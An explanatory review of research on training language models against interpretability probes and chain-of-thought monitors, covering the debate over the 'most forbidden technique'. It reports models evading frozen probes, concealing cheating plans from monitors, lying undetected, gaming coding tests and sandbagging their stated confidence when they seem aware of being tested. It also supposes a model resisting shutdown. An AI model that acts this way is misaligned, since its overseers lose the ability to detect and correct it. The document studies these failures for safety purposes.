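In supervised training, toxicity still rose with the penalty, but to 35% instead of 38%. Strengthening the penalty hardly helped: in a separate set of runs with ten probes, toxicity was 37% at λ = 1, 36% at 10, 32% at 100 and 34% at 1,000. The model could probably satisfy the frozen probes by changing its activations, however heavily the loss weighted them.

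The one-probe supervised run shows a little of the evasion that Goodhart's law predicts. The probe used in the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without a penalty, while fresh probes reached 0.973. We would expect this if the information had moved slightly away from that probe's direction but remained readable elsewhere. Wehner and Fritz think that training mostly lowered the scores of toxic and harmless answers together, and that refitting the threshold would therefore restore much of the probe's accuracy.

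### Did training with the classifier destroy information?

The classifier damaged detection more than the probes did, which Wehner and Fritz did not expect. They suggest that training the model to distinguish responses with different probe scores encourages it to keep the features the probe reads. But the classifier's pairs also differ in toxicity, and the probes were trained on the classifier's labels, so it is hard to see why only the probes' pairs would preserve those features.

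The fresh probes' AUROC of 0.770 is also oddly low, because the older, held-out probes scored 0.866 on the same model. A fresh linear probe could have learned the same weights as an old one, so it could have scored at least 0.866. A shortage of toxic examples may explain the gap. If Wehner and Fritz again fitted each probe to 500 responses, only about 55 would have been toxic, compared with about 115 from the original model. And if they tested the probes on the same 100 comments, the 0.770 is based on about 11 toxic answers and has a standard error of roughly 0.09.

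The labels may also have become less accurate. Training against the classifier removes answers that it recognises as toxic, so false positives may make up a larger share of the answers still labelled toxic, as they did in the 2021 study. A probe that correctly treated those false positives as harmless would get a lower AUROC.

Other work gives some reason to think part of the loss was real. In a submitted version of *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary DPO against toxicity removed substantial information from models' activations, especially in the upper layers. The models also lost information about unrelated properties such as input length, which looks more like general disturbance than concealment of toxicity.

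The loss of detection is unlikely to mean that a model has lost the ability to produce toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after DPO and found that the weights promoting toxic words had barely changed, although the model's output was less toxic. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) studied four models and found that the neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for at most 24% of the improvement. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the MLP blocks, close to half of which moved towards toxicity. Such widespread shifts could disturb what a probe reads even though no single weight changes much.

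A less toxic model isn't necessarily harder to interpret. Waldis and colleagues found that less toxic models tended to encode more information about whether their input was toxic. In one model, skipping single layers that strongly encoded toxicity generally made the output more toxic, presumably because a model has to recognise toxic input to avoid responding in kind.

### When the probe is updated during training

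Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained harder against the probes and compared frozen probes with continually updated ones. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that readily answered harmful requests. Each model generated its own answers, and the loss penalised activations that a probe classified as harmful. A second loss term kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

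With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero but the models remained harmful. Their score on StrongREJECT, which rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction past the probe's threshold, so the probe stopped flagging harmful answers even though the two sets of activations remained separable.

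After the models were trained against a frozen linear probe, new probes could still separate harmful from harmless text about as well as before. Their AUROC was 0.88 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. This is the clearest example so far of a monitor, here the frozen probe, failing while the concept remains easy to detect.

Libon and colleagues then refitted the probe to the model's current activations after every update. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, and the models became much less harmful. New linear probes trained afterwards still scored between 0.85 and 0.90. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same contrast between frozen and updated probes, but its design is so similar that it may describe an earlier stage of the same work.

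The models became less harmful, but their responses also got worse in ways the harmfulness score doesn't measure. Libon and colleagues chose versions that kept at least 95% of their original average score on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. But these versions explicitly refused harmful requests at most 1% of the time. They often changed the subject or gave useless instructions, and much of their output, especially from Mistral, was broken text. Broken text gets an excellent harmfulness score, so Goodhart's law applies to the measure of behaviour as well. Similarly, a hospital assistant that answered an objecting patient with gibberish would no longer be sycophantic, but it wouldn't be useful either.

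AUROC alone would not have shown that the frozen probe's threshold failed, and Wehner and Fritz do not report how many toxic answers their old probes would have flagged at the original threshold. Ordinary training damages a probe's ranking less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept similar AUROCs on later versions of four model families, although the relevant direction rotated by up to 35 degrees. Thresholds still need checking, because one chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

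### Whether several probes help

Using ten probes instead of one made no clear difference to toxicity in either of Wehner and Fritz's experiments. In preference training, it raised the held-out probes' AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994, a large improvement that may not hold up because it comes from one run of each kind. Supervised training showed no such gain. Wehner and Fritz conclude that developers who can fit fresh probes after training have little need for a large set of probes during training.

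Libon and colleagues found that a detector combining several probes, which flags a token if any one of them does, made Llama less harmful than a single probe did at a similar level of general ability. The number of probes mattered little in Mistral, where results for sets of 1 to 64 largely overlapped. In the frozen design, the model still learned to evade the combined detector, as it had the single probe.

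### From toxicity to deception

Toxicity is a forgiving test because it is visible in the text. If a probe stops working, a classifier or a human reader can notice and provide labels for a new one. Wehner and Fritz therefore present their study as a proof of concept, and never expected the probe to beat a text classifier. Probes would be most useful for behaviour that readers can't see. If the hospital's assistant told a patient to stay at home while its activations indicated that fainting was dangerous, a reader of the transcript might see only an honest mistake.

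Libon and colleagues did part of this with Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. They fitted probes to cases where a model had been instructed to deceive, which made the labels easy to obtain. They then tested whether the model would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated probe and up to 0.75 with several, and its answers stayed coherent.

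Fresh probes still detected instructed lies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. For lies told under pressure, the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it. Training therefore removed little of the signal, but a probe fitted to instructed lies detected pressured lies poorly even before training. A developer who can label only the easy cases may never find out how well a probe works on harder ones.

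*The Obfuscation Atlas* (FAR AI, 2026) found that training a model against a deception detector can leave it deceptive but undetected, depending on the training set-up.

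## The dispute over keeping interpretability out of training

Many people in AI safety believe developers should never train a model on what interpretability tools detect inside it, even when early results look good. The dispute intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire, the company behind RLFR, proposed an approach to training based on such readings. The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest, and experiments can test several of the claims they dispute.

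### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He complains that developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again, without seeing what the model is learning. Under what he calls intentional design, developers would use interpretability tools to see what the model would learn from each training example, and let it learn only the part they want.

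His example is a text in which a model does simple sums while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activations at each token and calculates a score for every SAE feature:

score_i = average over tokens of f_i · (d_i · g)

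Here f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction. Suppose the hospital trains its assistant on a reply in which a doctor gave firm but rather curt advice. The feature "stands by earlier advice" has strengths of 2 and 1 at two tokens, and d·g is −0.3 and −0.2. Its score is (−0.6 − 0.2)/2 = −0.4. Training moves against the gradient, so it would strengthen a feature with a negative score. If "curt reply" also scores −0.4, training on this reply would strengthen curtness as much as firmness, and the hospital would want only the firmness.

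McGrath admits that this way of reading gradients is "somewhat hacky". Because the formula multiplies by f_i, a feature inactive throughout the text always scores zero, even if training is about to make the model start using it.

Removing the unwanted lesson is harder than finding it. According to McGrath, projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model learns to express the same thing another way. He says other algorithms avoid this, and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop", or not pushing directly against what the model is learning from the data. RLFR's frozen-model reward is one of his examples. He would eventually like a language model, given a written set of principles, to monitor what is learned from every example and select what to keep.

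### The rule against it

Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the dispute took place, recognised this as "the most forbidden technique". The phrase comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output by some method, and developers analyse that method with an interpretability technique. Mowshowitz says they may train on the output but never on the method or on what the technique finds. His argument has three premises:

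1. Developers need the technique to find out when a model is misbehaving.
2. Training on the technique's findings teaches the model to misbehave in ways the technique misses.
3. Developers then lose sight of the model exactly where they most need to see it, which costs more than the training gains.

He concludes that they should train on outputs alone, which rules out even indirect use of a reading. If the hospital's probe flags some replies and the hospital repairs the training conversations that caused them, the bad habits that remain will tend to be those the probe can't detect. He also doesn't think it helps much to keep updating the detector.

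One LessWrong user wondered whether Goodfire's plan is exempt from the rule, since choosing among parts of a gradient is different from penalising a detected thought. Another replied that the difference would matter only if developers could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise training would put the unwanted behaviour into the parts they don't understand.

Anthropic's work on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives this reply some support. According to *The Story So Far*, a guide to interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the company suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code, hoping to make the model less aggressive in its use of computers. The model became more aggressive, apparently because it had used those features to recognise actions it should avoid. A developer who relied on feature labels to keep "unsafe code" out of training could make the same mistake.

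### Why a detector might need to stay out of training

The critics' main argument is that training on a model's internals makes the result harder to check afterwards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long synthesis of the debate, quotes Bronson Schoen's version of it. Developers who train on behaviour can still inspect the model's written reasoning and then its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may only have learned to hide it there, and they have no earlier stage left to inspect.

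The same synthesis describes a calculation by Matt MacDermott. Suppose only 10% of the available ways to train a model produce an aligned one, meaning one that pursues what its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers try one way after another and keep the first model that passes,

P(aligned | passes) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

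If they instead train the model to pass the test, and the test is easy to fool, nearly every model passes and the chance stays at about 10%. The example assumes the second premise rather than proving it, but it shows how useful a test can be to developers who leave it out of training.

In response, McGrath proposes using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. In MacDermott's example, developers train on one test and hold back another that is equally accurate. If the two tests fail in unrelated ways, passing the second raises the chance that the model is aligned from 10% to 50%. But if models that wrongly pass the first test also pass the second, the chance stays at about 10%. The proposal therefore depends on how closely the tools' failures are related.

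McGrath would use fast tools such as SAEs during training and save slower ones for testing. The slower tools include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He concedes that his solutions are all still hypothetical. He also concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent of each other they can be.

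### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered the critics on 7 February 2026 in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He isn't neutral, since he worked on Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning and commented on McGrath's essay before it was published. He defends research on these methods but says he doesn't know whether using them in the most advanced models would do more good than harm.

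Nanda first argues that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. Rewarding answers that look good to a judge also encourages answers that only look good, yet nobody forbids such rewards. He sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour but not for internals, which may reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it detected that it was in training. Schoen answers that training on behaviour leaves developers with other detectors they haven't trained on. This explains why critics treat the two differently, but it shows only that developers must keep some detector out of training, which they could do while training on another.

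Nanda next makes a similar point, that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work, and training against a probe for one concept may leave probes for other concepts intact.

He also thinks it matters whether the model has an easy alternative to getting around the block, because training tends to find the easiest change that lowers the loss. If there is no other way to do well, the block must withstand every workaround training can find. But when the model can also do well by learning what the developers wanted, the block only has to be harder to get around than the intended behavior is to learn. In the gender-bias test of Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, for example, the block on the stereotype didn't have to be perfect, because the model could learn the grammar instead.

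This explains why McGrath can list that method among his inspirations and still warn that projecting out a concept fails when the data requires that concept. But an available alternative doesn't guarantee success. In BLOCK-EM, the misalignment came back with enough training even though there was one.

Another participant in the debate argued that the harm depends on how superficial the measured feature is. This participant weighs how easily a model can disguise the feature without damaging its own thinking against how strongly training favours the misbehaviour. Suppose a model resists being shut down because that would stop it from achieving its goals. A linear probe would probably be a poor defence, since the model could represent the same plan along another direction. A tool that detected something the plan couldn't work without might hold up much better. The participant doubts that many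 people who train on probes have good reason to think theirs is such a tool.

Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit every 100 steps or so than about frozen probes. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one. Continual refitting puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind, although he expects it to work better as a training method. However, when Libon and colleagues refitted their probe throughout training, new linear probes still worked afterwards. Their runs may have been too short to show the damage, which Nanda expects to appear eventually.

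The purpose of the training may matter too. Nanda speculates that teaching a model to write tidier code would do little harm to later audits, while training it not to cheat on tests might damage tools for detecting deception in general.

Finally, he questions whether interpretability is already a useful test. In February he said he didn't trust any existing lie detector. He also said the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards (the reports published with its models) were experimental and didn't carry much weight.

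The later system card for Claude Mythos Preview weakens this argument. According to *The Story So Far*, Anthropic's probe indicated that the model knew it was being tested 8 to 17% of the time. In another case, the model had stumbled on the answers to a set of questions, and it gave the correct answer but expressed low confidence. A tool that translates activations into English suggested that it chose to do so because high confidence would look suspicious. Developers want tests to find this kind of behavior, but these tools are still far from dependable lie detectors. When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, nobody could tell how much of it remained.

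### Byrnes's exception for a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks Mowshowitz is right about today's language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that another design could avoid the problem. His example of such a design is human compassion. People feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read their own beliefs and turn the reading into a reward.

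Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simplified version, beliefs are a vector b, and the value of a thought is w·b, where the weights w represent desires. Rewards change w, while b changes to predict the world better. If the hospital built its assistant like this, a penalty for planning to mislead a patient would lower the value of such plans without directly teaching the assistant to represent them differently. A language model doesn't separate the two this way, so a penalty can change the representations that the probe reads.

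A few days later, Byrnes added a correction. Even if the reward can't directly create evasion, it can still favour evasion that already exists. If the system happens to try a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the plan escapes the penalty, so the system will try it more often.

RLFR's frozen reader has a similar strength and weakness. Byrnes calls the brain-like design worth studying but doesn't claim it would be safe.

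### Does training on a tool always spoil it?

The second premise is the easiest to test, and *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews much of the evidence. It starts from a proof in *The Obfuscation Atlas* about reinforcement learning. With a probe penalty in the reward, the usual methods follow the gradient

E[(r(y) − βp(h)) · ∇ log π(y)]

where y is the model's text, π(y) is the probability that the model writes it, r(y) is the reward for the task, and p(h) is the probe's score. The probe's score only multiplies the gradient of log π(y). No term pushes the model to write the same text with different activations.

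If two replies each earn a task reward of 1, β is 1, and the probe scores them 0.8 and 0.2, their total rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. Training will favour the second reply, whether it is more honest or just worded in a way the probe doesn't detect.

Whether models become honest or learn to fool the probe seems to depend on how well it detects lies. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an earlier FAR AI study in which models could earn a higher reward by lying undetected. When models were trained with reinforcement learning and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, they learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80%, or when training kept them close to an honest original model. *The Obfuscation Atlas* also found that a stronger penalty and keeping models closer to the original made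 honest behaviour more likely.

Its hardest result to reconcile with the rule comes from models trained without any probe. These models learned to cheat on programming tasks that allowed it. The AUROC of general deception probes on this cheating fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even when the researchers fitted the probes after training. Only a new probe fitted to examples of the cheating itself still worked, with an AUROC of 1.00. Adding a probe to the reward did not increase the change in the models' activations.

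Even if a developer keeps interpretability out of training, the test can therefore still stop working, because training on outputs can change what the model treats as dishonest. After this training, models were more likely to say that this kind of cheating was acceptable.

Other evidence, from the *RL-Obfuscation* experiment described in the July review, supports the rule. Researchers explicitly rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so the activations had changed as well as the wording. These models had no honest way to earn a high reward, which fits Nanda's argument about alternatives. Developers may not know in advance whether a real task has an honest solution that training can find.

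Including a probe in the loss directly affects the activations, but even then the results vary. Libon and colleagues' frozen probe stopped flagging harmful answers, while Wehner and Fritz could still detect toxicity with held-out probes. The second premise is therefore false as a universal claim, but good evidence supports it as a warning about weak detectors, long training and tasks that reward the misbehaviour.

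### Written reasoning as a limited parallel

The experiment behind Mowshowitz's essay monitored a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, rather than its activations. In 2025, OpenAI trained such a model on programming tasks and lowered its reward when a monitor found plans to cheat in the chain of thought. According to Mowshowitz, this at first made the model more capable without making it cheat more. With further training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer detected it. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought.

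The set-up may have made concealment unusually easy. Josh Levy, whose comment the April synthesis discusses, points out that the monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its changes to the code. The model could therefore escape the penalty by leaving its plan unwritten. If the monitor had had access to everything, solving the task honestly might have been easier than concealment.

Later studies found that the damage can spread and is difficult to avoid. In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues found that a model that learns to conceal its reasoning can also do so on tasks it never trained on. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training on outputs alone can have a similar effect. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may make its reasoning look safe too. Training also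 reinforces safe-looking reasoning that leads to safe answers, because the answers depend on the reasoning before them. As with probes, training only on outputs does not guarantee that a chain of thought will stay free of obfuscation.

Developers have also broken the rule by accident. OpenAI found that automated graders had read the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Its analysis found no sign that the mistake had made the reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time. In September 2026,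 OpenAI said that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, advises against training reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

Training on a probe score may be less risky in some ways than training on the chain of thought. A chain of thought is text that the model generates, so a reward for it directly changes what the model writes, while a probe score in the reward affects activations only indirectly. Developers can also hold back probes from other layers or fit new ones after training, whereas every monitor that reads only the text will miss a plan that has moved into the activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* adds that people lose less when a probe fails, because they can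 read a chain of thought but can't read raw activations.

In other ways, written reasoning is safer. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, current models can't carry out long reasoning without writing it down, which makes a complicated plan hard to hide. Activations contain both short and long reasoning, but people need a tool to inspect them, and the tool may detect the wrong pattern. They are also the last place to look, which is why Schoen wanted to protect them. OpenAI's 2025 result is therefore a good reason to test for concealment after training on a probe, but it isn't a basis for predicting how often the test will find any.

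### Who should have to prove what

Schoen fears that companies will assume a useful training method is harmless until someone shows that it makes models conceal their thinking, which he calls an inverted burden of proof. Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily test for this concealment. He would also want them to show that the method had failed to achieve its purpose or that the tool it broke was important.

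The second demand is hard to meet. A deception probe that looks unimportant today may become important in a more capable model, and by then developers may have made the practice that damages it part of their training. Outsiders also can't easily test a company's private model.

How much a developer should have to prove depends on what it wants to do. If researchers train a small open model against a probe and the probe fails, little is lost, and both sides get the evidence they say they need. A company that wants to release its model should have to prove more, because it controls the model and the training records, and other people would suffer much of the harm from a concealed fault. It should name a detector that it kept out of training, explain why that detector is unlikely to share the training probe's blind spots, and show that the detector still works on the finished model.

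People also disagree about how soon this will matter. Nanda expected little near-term use in the largest models, because changing their training systems is difficult and expensive. A commenter who knew such systems thought adding a probe to the reward would take a few days. Some critics objected less to the research than to Goodfire possibly selling it to leading AI companies, which Nanda thought was an unlikely business plan. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, along with its own reproduction of RLFR.

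*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* (2025) proposes a compromise. Developers would train on interpretability last, evaluate the model just before that stage, and trust the final model no more than the earlier one. If the hospital did this and found that its assistant, before the probe training, still told patients with chest pain to stay at home when they objected, a clean probe reading from the final version would not be enough reason to use it.
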